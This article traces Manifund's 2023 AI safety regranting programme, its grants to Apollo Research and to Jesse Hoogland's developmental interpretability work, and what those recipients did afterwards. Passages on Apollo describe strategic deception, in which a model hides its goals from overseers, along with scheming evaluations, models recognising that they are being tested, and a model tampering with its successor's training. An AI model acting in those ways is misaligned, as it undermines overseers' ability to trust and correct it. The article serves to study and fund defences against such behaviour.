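# Manifund's 2023 "What we're funding" posts and the early AI safety grants they describe

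## The regranting programme and what the two posts reported

Manifund is a small American charity that runs a website where people propose charitable projects and others fund them. Austin Chen, co-founder of the play-money prediction market Manifold, started it in early 2023 with Rachel Weinberg. They divided the work loosely, with Weinberg writing more of the code and Chen handling marketing, fundraising and communications. In July 2023 they gave a group of individuals their own budgets to make grants, mostly for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Chen reported the first grants in two newsletter posts titled "What we're funding", the first covering the programme's opening week and the second covering weeks two to four. He listed the amounts and recipients, often quoted the funders' reasons, and also described what was going badly.

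### Regranting and its model

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to chosen people, called regrantors, who decide which projects to fund. The donor gives up control over individual grants and hopes to benefit from the regrantors' knowledge of people a central office would not meet.

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this on a large scale in 2022. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced the programme that February in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, arguing that large funders often do not know of the best opportunities. The Fund offered part-time grantmakers budgets, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. Its staff screened each recommendation, chiefly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law. The Fund paid the grantmakers according to the quality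 and volume of their grants and kept their names private.

Four months later Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, called regranting the funding model that excited them most. They had recruited more than 100 regrantors and set aside more than $100 million. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and staff usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. The team thought it would otherwise have missed most of these opportunities, and it spent less than half as much of its own time per dollar as it did on its open call for applications. However, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and the team thought it was too early to judge the new projects by their work. It planned a fuller review for October, the month before FTX collapsed.

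One of the Fund's regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, so Chen had received funding through regranting before he ran his own version of it.

### Manifund's terms

In its launch announcement, which Weinberg co-wrote, Manifund promised about $2 million over six months. An anonymous donor had given $1.5 million of it, and smaller grants came from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Fourteen regrantors received between $50,000 and $400,000 each. They could support any cause, though Manifund had picked people who prioritised preventing global catastrophes. Manifund expected to be most useful to those who needed between $1,000 and $200,000.

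The announcement compared this with the "~$100m" it said the Future Fund had distributed through regranting. The Fund had set aside about that much, but by its own count it had granted less than a third of it, with more than three months still to run.

Manifund departed from its model, the Future Fund, on pay and secrecy. Its regrantors were volunteers. Chen put off the question of paying them because he thought a fair scheme was hard to design and suspected that the Future Fund's had created bad incentives. Manifund published everything about a grant, including the names of the regrantor and the recipient, and sent applicants with sensitive projects to other funders.

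Manifund had two groups of regrantors, funded separately. According to its review of the year, the anonymous donor, "D", wanted to fund particular people and nominated five regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Chen and Weinberg thought five was too few, so they added a second group with about $50,000 each, deliberately betting on people with little or no record of grantmaking. They financed this group mainly from a general-support grant to Manifund by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of AI safety work. The maximum budgets for D's five regrantors added up to about $2 million, but their pool was $1.4 million, so they could not all have spent their full budgets, which mattered at the end of the year.

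### From conversation to payment

The grant that Chen featured in the first roundup shows the usual order of events. Adam Gleave, one of D's five regrantors, had mentored Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and still worked with him. Gleave decided to put $10,500 towards introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and publicly explained why the material was needed and why Farrugia-Roberts should write it. Under the launch rules, Manifund's staff then check that a grant is legitimate, legal and in keeping with the charity's mission, but do not reassess its merit. Once they approve it, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund expected all of this to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

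Applicants without such a connection could use the open call, a public listing where anyone can post a project and ask for money. Regrantors could fund these proposals from their budgets, and independent donors could give their own money, much as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

### The founders' own budgets

Chen and Weinberg had included themselves among the $50,000 regrantors, which drew the angriest exchange under the announcement. An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was dating Manifold's founder, and wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had in fact married the month before. He said he had consulted Manifund's board of advisors and the blogger Scott Alexander, for whom Manifund was building its first site, before hiring Weinberg for six weeks and later full-time. He wrote that the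 budgets existed mainly so that the two of them could use their own product as a regrantor would. He invited critics to judge the two grants Weinberg had recommended so far.

Weinberg admitted that she had felt uncomfortable with the idea and had at first told Chen she did not want the budget. She also agreed that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker elsewhere. But making grants had already led her to improve the questions that prompt a write-up, the display of projects short of money and the way applicants set funding targets. She added that the $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account, and she thought her grants were a better use of it.

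Two commenters objected less to the testing than to the amount, and suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 might be enough. Chen replied that $10,000 covers a month or two of someone's salary, which is a single grant. Another commenter thought that only the anonymous donor had standing to object, and the founders answered that they had told their main donor in advance. That only partly answers the objection, because the small budgets came mostly from SFF's money. Testing their own programme is a good reason for the founders to hold some budget, but a weaker reason for them to hold as much as the people they had picked for their judgement.

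A commenter named Gideon made a different criticism, about regranting itself. He pointed out that the method is useful because it reaches people whom central funders miss, and that regrantors who all move in the same circles will find the same people. He saw nobody from Africa or Latin America on the list and little representation from Asia. One regrantor replied that he did live in Latin America, but that this had almost no effect on what he funded, and that he thought variety of knowledge mattered more. Manifund's team accepted the criticism. They called the first group extremely centred on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area, and attributed this to their own location and contacts. A week later they added Renan Araujo, whose network extended across Southeast Asia, India and South America.

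### The slow first week

In the first roundup, *Manifund: what we're funding (week 1)*, dated 15 July, Austin Chen (2023) was pleased with the publicity. One proposal had topped the technology forum Hacker News, seven new small donors had appeared, and fifteen people had applied to become regrantors. He was less happy with the grants, which totalled about $70,000 across six large ones. Even that total overstates the first week's activity, since regrantors had held their budgets for some weeks before the public launch.

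A commenter on the launch announcement had warned that regrantors might fail to spend their money, and Chen had replied that this was already among his main worries. In the roundup he offered three guesses at the cause of the slowness: regrantors were busy, write-ups took time, and funders were playing "funder chicken", in which several funders like a project but each waits for another to pay. Waiting is rational for each of them, because a regrantor who lets somebody else fund a good project keeps the money for the next one, but it leaves the applicant without a grant in the meantime.

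Chen's first remedy was a "grantathon", an online evening for writing and reviewing grant proposals. Weinberg also added voting on proposals to help regrantors see which ones were worth considering.

### Weeks two to four

Manifund's August post, *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, reported more than $600,000 in new commitments to 12 projects. Much of the money came from three regrantors: Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, both researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a trading firm.

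| Project and recipient | Amount | Who initiated it | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $310,000 | Several regrantors, with Manifund coordinating | Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch (regrants) |
| Developmental interpretability, Jesse Hoogland | $112,000 | Hoogland, through the open call | Mostly Hubinger (regrant), with 10% matching from Weinberg |
| Paper on agency and (dis)empowerment, Damiano and Pietro | $60,000 | Hubinger | Hubinger (regrant) |
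| Cavity-preventing bacteria, Aaron Silverbook | $40,000 | Silverbook, through the open call | Chen and Isaak Freeman (regrants, as equity), plus small donors |
| Activation vector steering, Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple | $30,000 | Abramovitch | Abramovitch and Hubinger (regrants) |
| Trajectory models and agent simulators, Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Abramovitch, the month before | Dylan Mavrides (independent donor) |
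| Five AI safety hackathons, Esben Kran | $10,000 | Anton Makiievskyi | Half Makiievskyi (independent donor), half Araujo (regrant) |
| VaccinateCA, Karl Yang | $10,000 | Chen | Chen (retroactive grant) |
| "Alignment is Hard", Alexander Bistagne | $6,000 | Independent donors | Independent donors, among them Greg Colbourn |
| Neuronpedia, Johnny Lin | $2,500 | Lin, through the open call | Chen |
| Solar4Africa app, Sophia Pung | $500 | Pung, through the open call | Chen |
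| LimbX robotic limb and other projects, Vik Gupta | $500 | Gupta, through the open call | Chen |

The sums total $606,500. Apollo received 51% of the total, and Apollo and developmental interpretability together received 70%. AI safety projects received about 92%. The largest sum outside AI was an investment in Silverbook's startup, which planned to sell a genetically modified mouth bacterium to prevent cavities. Chen also rewarded VaccinateCA, a finished project that had called pharmacies to find out where vaccines were available, and gave $500 each to two projects by students and inventors.

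Mavrides's $25,000, Makiievskyi's $5,000 and the $6,000 for Bistagne came from the donors' own money rather than from regranting budgets. These gifts total $36,000, which is consistent with Chen's figure of more than $35,000 from independent donors. The remaining money, about $570,000, came from the regrantors' budgets, and a few people controlled most of it. Hubinger contributed to four of the twelve projects, and those four totalled $512,000. Manifund raised his budget and Abramovitch's by $50,000 each to recognise the grants they had initiated.

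Weekly funding also grew less than the totals of $70,000 and $600,000 suggest, because the second roundup covers three weeks and half its total is one grant, to Apollo. The other eleven projects received $296,500, or just under $100,000 a week. That is a modest improvement on the first week, and it is hard to credit the grantathon with it when so much depended on two or three active regrantors.

Chen listed funder chicken as a problem again in August, calling it "funding chicken". To address it for Apollo, Manifund brought the interested regrantors together so they could agree on shares. For Hoogland, Weinberg considered a dominant assurance contract, under which people who pledge to a project get their money back with a bonus if it misses its target, so early pledgers have nothing to lose. She instead offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Hubinger accepted. Manifund also set up a shared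 Slack channel with other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy (a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving), and suggested a common application form.

The programme had advertised speed, but Chen also admitted that Manifund was slow to give applicants feedback and to support the people it had funded. He asked anyone who had waited a week to send a reminder. The payment company Wise had also closed Manifund's account, which made transfers abroad harder and more expensive. In a comment on the forum copy of the roundup, Manifund guessed that Wise cost about 0.5% in currency fees and PayPal 3–4%.

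### After the roundups

Chen planned the roundups as a weekly newsletter, but the second appeared three weeks after the first, and no third is known. The newsletter continued as Manifund's *The Fox Says*, with longer, less frequent pieces. In September 2025 it published Abramovitch's attempt to measure the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos. Chen wrote in his introduction that he had wanted better estimates of the impact of the work Manifund funds.

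Manifund remained constrained by funding in 2023. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application* asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million, when the founders had raised about $2.4 million and committed about $0.8 million of it. Sempere (2023) supported them in *Quick thoughts on Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy* and disclosed that they had given him a $50,000 budget. He argued that they were competent, since Manifold had built a far better prediction market than an older rival, and he thought its people could similarly outdo the established funds. But he called the worth of the grants still undetermined and proposed comparing what Manifund, SFF, Open Philanthropy and others had funded that year. Open Philanthropy did not fund the application.

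By the end of December Manifund had sent $2.01 million to 54 grants, about three times what the two roundups had reported. At a review in September, D had judged the grants somewhat better than expected. But D's regrantors, except Hubinger, were too busy to look for projects, and much of their money stayed unspent until the last weeks of the year. Then several of them recommended grants at once, for more than the pool held, and Manifund had to turn down two that it would normally have approved. Chen and Weinberg took the late rush as a sign of waste, since the best opportunities were unlikely to have all turned up in December.

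The programme continued after its first six months. According to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects by June 2026. In the latest cycle, from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants, an average of about $14,000 each. The largest recipient, the research group Forethought, received $365,000 from five regrantors, or 18% of the money spent. Abramovitch, Chen and Joel Becker, a fellow recruit of Araujo's, were still making grants. So was Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, who now had his own regranting budget.

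## Apollo Research: the largest grant

Apollo Research received about half the money in the second roundup. It tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. It launched in London in May 2023 with a team of eight. Marius Hobbhahn was its chief executive and Lee Sharkey led its research strategy.

Apollo's launch announcement focused on strategic deception, in which a model seems to share its developers' aims but has different ones that it hides from its overseers. The founders believed that many paths to an AI catastrophe involve such a model, and that detecting deception was the most important problem they could make progress on.

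Apollo planned to work on deception through behavioural evaluations and interpretability. Behavioural evaluations test what a model does when people prompt it or train it further. Apollo meant to split deception into simpler abilities, such as having goals, planning how to reach them and understanding one's own situation, and to test for each one separately. The announcement compared this to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. The founders thought it was not yet good enough for the most advanced models, but expected to need it eventually because a sufficiently capable model could fool any test of its behaviour.

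Apollo hoped to become an outside auditor of AI companies. It had enough money to start but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. It had not decided whether to remain a non-profit. It could have sold audits, but the founders worried about the incentives, since an auditor paid by its clients has a reason to please them. They wrote that charitable or public money would ideally pay for everything.

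### How the three regrantors shared the cost

Apollo asked on Manifund for money to hire three more researchers or engineers. Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch agreed to contribute after the usual period of funders waiting for each other to commit first. The project's public ledger lists gifts of $200,000, $100,000, $9,999 and $250 but doesn't name the donors. Abramovitch's profile page shows that he gave the $9,999, so the two large sums almost certainly came from Hume and Hubinger, though it is unclear which of them gave more. The total was well above $200,000, the top of Manifund's intended range.

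Abramovitch gave the least of the three but wrote the longest explanation. He thought several team members could have worked at leading AI companies. He also thought Apollo might become a centre for AI safety in Europe and usefully spend more than $20 million a year within four years. He trusted his judgement of Hobbhahn's character. He wanted Apollo to become a non-profit instead of a company selling audits, and thought donations in its first few years would be pivotal for this.

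Abramovitch also had reservations, and Apollo replied to them on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page. He found the organisation expensive per person. Apollo answered that it budgeted about $200,000 a year for each employee, including computing, insurance and office costs, while salaries alone started above that for many technical jobs at safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Abramovitch also wondered why Open Philanthropy and SFF had not paid for everything. He guessed that they were afraid of seeding another organisation that would speed up AI development, or wanted other donors to pay. Apollo replied that it trained no models, so it could not easily turn into a developer. Abramovitch worried, too, that nobody had worked out how much Apollo should receive, which gave it a reason to keep fundraising. Apollo said that its target was finite and that it could immediately use more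 money to hire.

### Hume's reasons

The roundup quoted Hume's reasons, the first of which was the founders' published research. He said it had contributed significantly to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, a method of breaking a neural network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Hume worked on interpretability at Anthropic, so he could judge the research's influence there more easily than outsiders could. In a separate comment on Manifund, he wrote that research Hobbhahn did in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had helped inform the Anthropic team's strategy.

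This was the best evidence Hume offered, but it concerned interpretability. Manifund now praises Apollo for its achievements in testing models' behaviour, and Hume cited no earlier work by the founders in that area.

He had also met Hobbhahn and Sharkey and was confident they would do a good job. Readers of the roundup could not check this judgement. Regranting is meant to draw on such private judgements, but relying on them makes the public explanation less informative than it looks.

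Hume then argued that there was room for many more people in evaluations of alignment and dangerous capabilities. An outsider could partly check this by counting the organisations in the field. Apollo named one doing similar work, ARC Evals (now METR), which was examining a wider range of abilities, such as whether models could copy themselves or acquire resources. Apollo described its approach as narrower and deeper. It thought a second team would be worth having even without that difference, because its mistakes would be somewhat independent of the first team's.

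Hume considered this research cost-effective because people could do it well outside a major AI company and without much computing power. Apollo trained no large models, so the claim about computing was plausible, although Apollo told donors that computing and salaries were its biggest expenses. Even then, it was more doubtful that people could do the work well from outside. Apollo had already warned in its launch announcement that its audits would depend on how much access the companies gave it, and that it would eventually need to look inside their models.

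The last reason was that a London office could hire talented people who would struggle to get an American visa. The visa problem was well known, but the hiring was a prediction. Apollo supported the prediction by saying that it knew many capable people who could not find safety jobs. It expected to have 15 to 30 employees by June 2024 if it could raise the money.

### What Apollo did next

In its 2026 appeal for new regranting money, Manifund said its regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023. But Manifund's ledger, whose dates are approximate, shows that the project had received about $325,000 by the end of that year, and small later gifts brought the total to $339,409. Manifund said Apollo had since grown to around forty people, built the first empirical evaluations for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims), and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic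 before release.

Apollo Research reported in its *18-month update* (2024) that it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and published a detailed paper alongside OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI also named Apollo among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), and said that such testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

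Apollo later came to think this sort of testing was inadequate. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who see only the finished model, shortly before release, miss too much. A misaligned model might do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider testing the model does not see. And models can recognise that they are being tested, so their good behaviour is less reassuring. Apollo therefore wanted its staff to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

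It obtained part of this in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the methods meant to keep them aligned and under control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

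Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he also thought it had fallen short of Altman's pledge.

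Given this history, Hume's argument about working outside a large company looks half right. Apollo did useful tests from outside for its first few years, and those tests probably helped it get inside access. But its staff now think the most important questions require access that only the companies can give.

### How much difference the grant made

Manifund provided a small share of Apollo's early funding, so Apollo's success does not show that Manifund's money caused it. Apollo told donors in 2023 that it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from smaller funders. That was enough to employ the existing team for about a year. Manifund acknowledges in its retrospective that Apollo had raised about $2 million before the Manifund grant, and calls the grant less exciting than some others for that reason. Manifund's $335,000 was about one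 seventh of the early money, or somewhat less counting the smaller funders. SFF had not finished its funding round when Apollo gave these figures, so the true share may have been lower.

The grant was to hire more people. At Apollo's figure of $200,000 per employee, $310,000 would pay three new researchers for about six months. Apollo said that no other funder had covered these positions and that its short runway made senior people reluctant to join. It also said that several funders had held back because they expected someone else to fill the gap. Manifund may have funded positions that would otherwise have stayed empty, or ones that another of those funders would have covered a few months later.

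The second reading seems more likely because so many funders admired the team. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further grant of $2,178,700. Manifund's grant most plausibly let Apollo hire a few people some months earlier than it otherwise would have. That could be valuable for a new organisation, but it is much less than a seventh of everything Apollo has done since.

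Manifund's later standards support the same conclusion. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's 2025 review of its grants, Richardson looked for early projects that needed money quickly and that Open Philanthropy might miss. Apollo was early, but Open Philanthropy had not missed it. In the same piece, Chen wrote that one pattern he saw in weaker regrants was large grants to organisations that already had plenty of money. He warned against applying this mechanically, because an organisation with a good record can sometimes use an extra dollar better than a new one.

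Manifund nevertheless attributes a return of "~10x" to the Apollo grant. It estimates that Apollo, which now has a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), raised about $20 million from investors in a 2026 seed round. Manifund does not set out the calculation, but $20 million is ten times the $2 million that Apollo had raised before Manifund's grant. Adding Manifund's contribution to the early money would reduce the multiple to between eight and nine. Both multiples depend on Manifund's estimate of the seed round.

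A donation buys no shares, so Manifund receives none of this return. The multiple only compares how much money later funders put in with how much earlier ones did, so even an exact figure would not show a charitable donor whether Apollo's tests had made anyone safer. It also gives every early dollar equal credit, including dollars that somebody else would have supplied. Manifund uses similar reasoning for the 53-fold return it claims on another 2023 grant.

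This investment is an ironic measure, because Abramovitch had hoped that early donations would help Apollo avoid becoming a company that sold its services. He had also offered a different test, saying he would bet that after one and a half to two years Apollo would have outperformed most grants per dollar, though he admitted that the bet was very hard to define. By December 2024 Apollo had tested o1, a more visible result than most small research grants produce. But that visibility doesn't establish Apollo's impact per dollar, and nobody has settled the bet.

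### Anthropic employees and an evaluator of AI companies

Hubinger and Hume both still work at Anthropic, which their early Manifund profiles listed as their employer. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* describes Hubinger as head of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team and Hume as head of a performance optimisation team there. Abramovitch has since left his trading firm and is now a statistician at the AI startup Mechanize. If the two large gifts came from Hume and Hubinger, Anthropic employees directed about 97% of the $310,000.

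Their jobs gave them knowledge that a general grantmaker would have lacked. Hume knew which outside research his team had used, and both could judge whether Apollo's plans were technically sensible. Manifund treated such people as a selling point, and its application to Open Philanthropy listed Anthropic and OpenAI first among the places its regrantors came from.

Apollo intended to audit companies like Anthropic, and according to Manifund it later tested Anthropic's models, so support from a company's employees could create a conflict of interest. Even well-meaning employees might favour an evaluator whose methods they like. The evaluator might be gentler with a company whose staff had supported it and might do so again. Rivals could also suspect bias if Apollo published unflattering results about their models, and so could members of the public comparing Apollo's reports on different companies.

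Several facts make this conflict fairly mild. The money belonged to Manifund's donors, and neither Anthropic nor the two regrantors stood to earn anything from the grant directly. The grant was a small part of Apollo's budget. Manifund published the regrantors' names, and Hume mentioned Anthropic in his first reason, so readers could discount his opinion. Manifund has a stricter standard for regrantors who fund projects they advise or take part in, and generally forbids them to pay their own salaries, but that standard doesn't address a regrantor whose employer the recipient may audit.

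There is no known public objection to the Anthropic employees' role in the grant. In the debate about the launch, people were angry instead about the conflict of interest in Weinberg's $50,000 budget, a sixth of what Hume and Hubinger apparently gave to Apollo alone.

Apollo now depends on AI companies more directly than it did through this grant. During the pilot, OpenAI decides what Apollo's staff may see, and OpenAI's arrangements with the assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, also lists Apollo in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for work on monitors that detect scheming.

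Manifund wants more regrantors from AI companies. In its 2026 plans, it has proposed that lab employees start putting some of their own money into their regranting budgets, now that many of them can sell their company shares. A regrantor who did this and funded an evaluator would be spending money earned from a company the evaluator might test, and would have a personal stake in the results if they still held shares.

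## Developmental interpretability: first money for a new research programme

Adam Gleave's grant to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, which Chen featured in the first roundup, paid for six weeks of work on singular learning theory. The second-largest grant in the August roundup went to Jesse Hoogland for research based on the same theory. Hoogland's project had no money before the grant, whereas Apollo already had about $2 million when Manifund's regrantors supported it.

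### The literature review

Gleave gave $10,530, six weeks' pay at an annual salary of $91,260, for a literature review. Other donors added $120. In the roundup, Manifund quoted Gleave's reasons: alignment researchers had suddenly become interested in the theory, a good introduction would save them time, and Farrugia-Roberts had already surveyed the literature for his master's thesis.

The roundup left out Gleave's doubts, which he had published on the project page. He was unsure that the theory would explain neural networks, since grand theories of deep learning appear now and again and rarely work out. He was also concerned that this one had existed for decades before machine-learning researchers took it up. He thought it was worth a small grant but wrote that he was not endorsing it.

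Farrugia-Roberts never wrote the planned review, and in *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory* he called the project a failure for that reason. He also said that he had mainly wanted to fill a gap between jobs with useful research, and that Gleave had chosen to emphasise the review. During the six weeks he replicated an experiment on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. That experiment became the basis of a paper with Hoogland's team, which was one of the main results of the larger grant. According to his Manifund profile, Farrugia-Roberts is now leading work on introductory material about singular learning theory.

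### Singular learning theory

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. If every possible setting of the weights is a place on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there, training moves downhill.

In simple statistical models, the error is lowest at a single point. In neural networks, many settings of the weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, suppose a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, predicts *y* = *abx*. If the correct answer is always zero, the model is right whenever either weight is zero, so the settings with the lowest error form two crossing lines. The usual statistical formulas fail at the point where the lines cross, which is called a singularity. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory to deal with such models.

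Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In a bowl with two weights, λ is 1, so making ε a hundred times smaller leaves a hundredth of the settings. In the example with crossing lines, λ is ½, and the same change leaves a tenth or slightly more. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary a good deal without changing what the model does, so the model is simpler than its number of weights suggests. Researchers can estimate a local version of the coefficient for a network's weights at any point in training.

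The coefficient also helps to explain why learning might happen in jumps. A Bayesian learner weighs all possible settings by how well they explain the data, and approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of *nL* + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 1, while a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 107 and the complex one 119, so the learner favours the simple one. With 2,000 examples, the scores are about 208 and 176, and the learner switches to the complex one. Such a switch is called a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

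Training takes a real network along a single path in many small steps rather than weighing every possibility, so the theory might not apply. Hoogland told Filan (2024), in *38.2*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that much of the work was finding out how far the theory's predictions held for real networks.

### Hoogland's six-month test

Developmental interpretability, which the University of Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet first proposed, studies how a model's internal structure forms during training, whereas most interpretability research examines finished models. If important structure appears in phase transitions, researchers could find those transitions and examine the network at those points. They might then notice a dangerous ability or value as it develops.

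In his Manifund proposal, Hoogland asked for six months' funding for a team that included Murfet. They would first finish analysing a toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions. Then they would study induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After that, they would use the loss and the learning coefficient to look for transitions in models whose internal circuits researchers already understood. They would compare what they found at each transition with the circuits present at the end of training. The theory would look much less useful if known circuits formed without any transition.

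Hoogland wrote that the team had reasons to think phase transitions "dominate the training process". He expected to confirm within six months that the programme was viable, and to see new alignment techniques within two years. When the team later launched its organisation, Timaeus, it acknowledged the main objection, which was that phase transitions exist but nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research.

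### The assurance contract and the match

Hoogland had also applied to the funders SFF and Lightspeed, but neither had yet committed any money. Weinberg considered a dominant assurance contract, which would have rewarded other regrantors for committing money first.

Suppose a project needs $100,000 and ten regrantors could each pledge $10,000. On a site like Kickstarter, they would get their money back if the project missed its target, so an early pledge is safe but earns nothing. In a dominant assurance contract, a sponsor also promises each pledger a bonus, say $500, if the project misses its target. If nine regrantors pledge and the tenth refuses, the nine recover their money and the sponsor pays them $4,500 in total. If all ten pledge, the project goes ahead and the sponsor pays no bonuses. This gives anyone who wants the project a reason to pledge early. But someone who expects it to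 fail can also pledge to collect the bonus, and a sponsor might spend charitable money on bonuses without funding any project.

Weinberg instead offered a simpler 10% match, which on a total of $112,000 would have come to about $10,000, a fifth of her budget. It is unclear how much this influenced Hubinger, since he already knew Hoogland well. If Weinberg would have given the $10,000 anyway, Hubinger's grant brought in no extra money from her.

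Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, a new regrantor, also contributed, and the total eventually reached $143,200.

### Hubinger's private knowledge

Hubinger had supervised Hoogland during two rounds of the MATS training programme. Richardson called this the "sweet spot for regranting", because donors could tell from public information that Hubinger was a good researcher, but not which other people's projects he knew to be promising. Manifund (2025) said it was more excited about grants to Hubinger's MATS students than about a grant to MATS itself, because the students had less money and were less visible.

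A mentor can also overrate a student he likes, or ideas he helped to shape. By October 2023 Hubinger was advising Timaeus as well. He knew his own students far better than most other applicants, so even if he was right that Hoogland was good, he might not have known whether someone else would have used the money better.

Richardson was somewhat reassured that several regrantors had backed the project. But they were less independent than their number suggests, because Kidd co-directed MATS, where Hubinger had taught Hoogland, and Weinberg had promised to match what others gave. In an earlier version of the review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) mentioned endorsements from the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, which were better outside evidence.

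Manifund tolerates such ties if regrantors disclose them. When Gleave supported Timaeus in 2024, he disclosed that he informally advised it and that Hoogland worked in his organisation's shared office. Chen approved the grant and wrote that Manifund did not generally require its regrantors to be free of conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers discount a recommendation, but it doesn't help applicants who lack a regrantor as a mentor.

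### What the research found

Hoogland and his colleagues announced Timaeus in late October 2023. They had been planning it since June, before Manifund announced its regranting programme, and the grant helped them start. SFF gave them $455,000 later that autumn.

Timaeus (2024) reported after four months that its researchers and their collaborators could accurately estimate the learning coefficient in simplified networks with up to 100 million weights. They had also found phase transitions in the toy network. In the paper that grew out of Farrugia-Roberts's experiment, they found distinct stages of learning in a language model with 3 million weights, including some that earlier measures had missed. Because the stages were not necessarily sudden, the team began calling them "developmental stages", a term from biology. It no longer expected all structure to form in this way, only enough to make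 the approach useful.

Hoogland had proposed that phase transitions dominate training. The team found clear ones in toy models but more gradual stages in small language models, which was a useful result for six months' work and a fair reason to continue. In his closing report on Manifund, Hoogland called the project "a major success", and Richardson likewise thought the research had validated its key idea about phase transitions. These judgements go further than the evidence, and the people who judged the programme viable were mostly those running or funding it. Researchers had also completed most of the work on two early papers, including the one on the toy network, before Timaeus launched, so Manifund deserves only part of the credit.

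The team then refined the coefficient to measure one part of a network, or the network's behaviour on one kind of text. Hoogland told Filan that this helped them study attention heads, components that pass information between words. When the team measured two similar heads on computer code, the results diverged, and further tests showed that one head specialised in code syntax. The team also found a circuit that the model used to match nested brackets and quotation marks. They still needed older methods to confirm it, such as disabling a head to see which predictions got worse. By the end of 2024, Timaeus had extended its methods to models with billions of weights.

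Hoogland had less success in applying this work directly to safety. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a follow-up proposal from 2024, he asked for $670,000 for four projects and raised $80,680. He reported the results in August 2026:

- The team did not build its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Other researchers did this successfully with a closely related method.
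- It did not attempt the project on jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get around a model's safeguards.
- It never published its planned work on better evaluations, though some of the ideas went into a later paper.
- Its work on why training favours simple solutions led to a position paper and to a method for influencing what models learn, which the team applied to biases in reward models.

Hoogland attributed the gaps partly to the missing money and partly to changing priorities. His prediction of new alignment techniques within two years was too optimistic, although the research produced tools that others could build on.

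### The merger into Resolution

Timaeus received two larger grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026, Timaeus's researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a non-profit called Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a friend's startup was already called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

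Resolution wants stronger reasons to be confident that very capable AI will be safe than testing alone can provide. Its founders plan to pursue several theoretical approaches at once and to automate much of the research. They hope singular learning theory will show when and where to intervene in training. They do not expect it to show what behaviour to aim for, and look to the British team's work on supervising advanced models for that.

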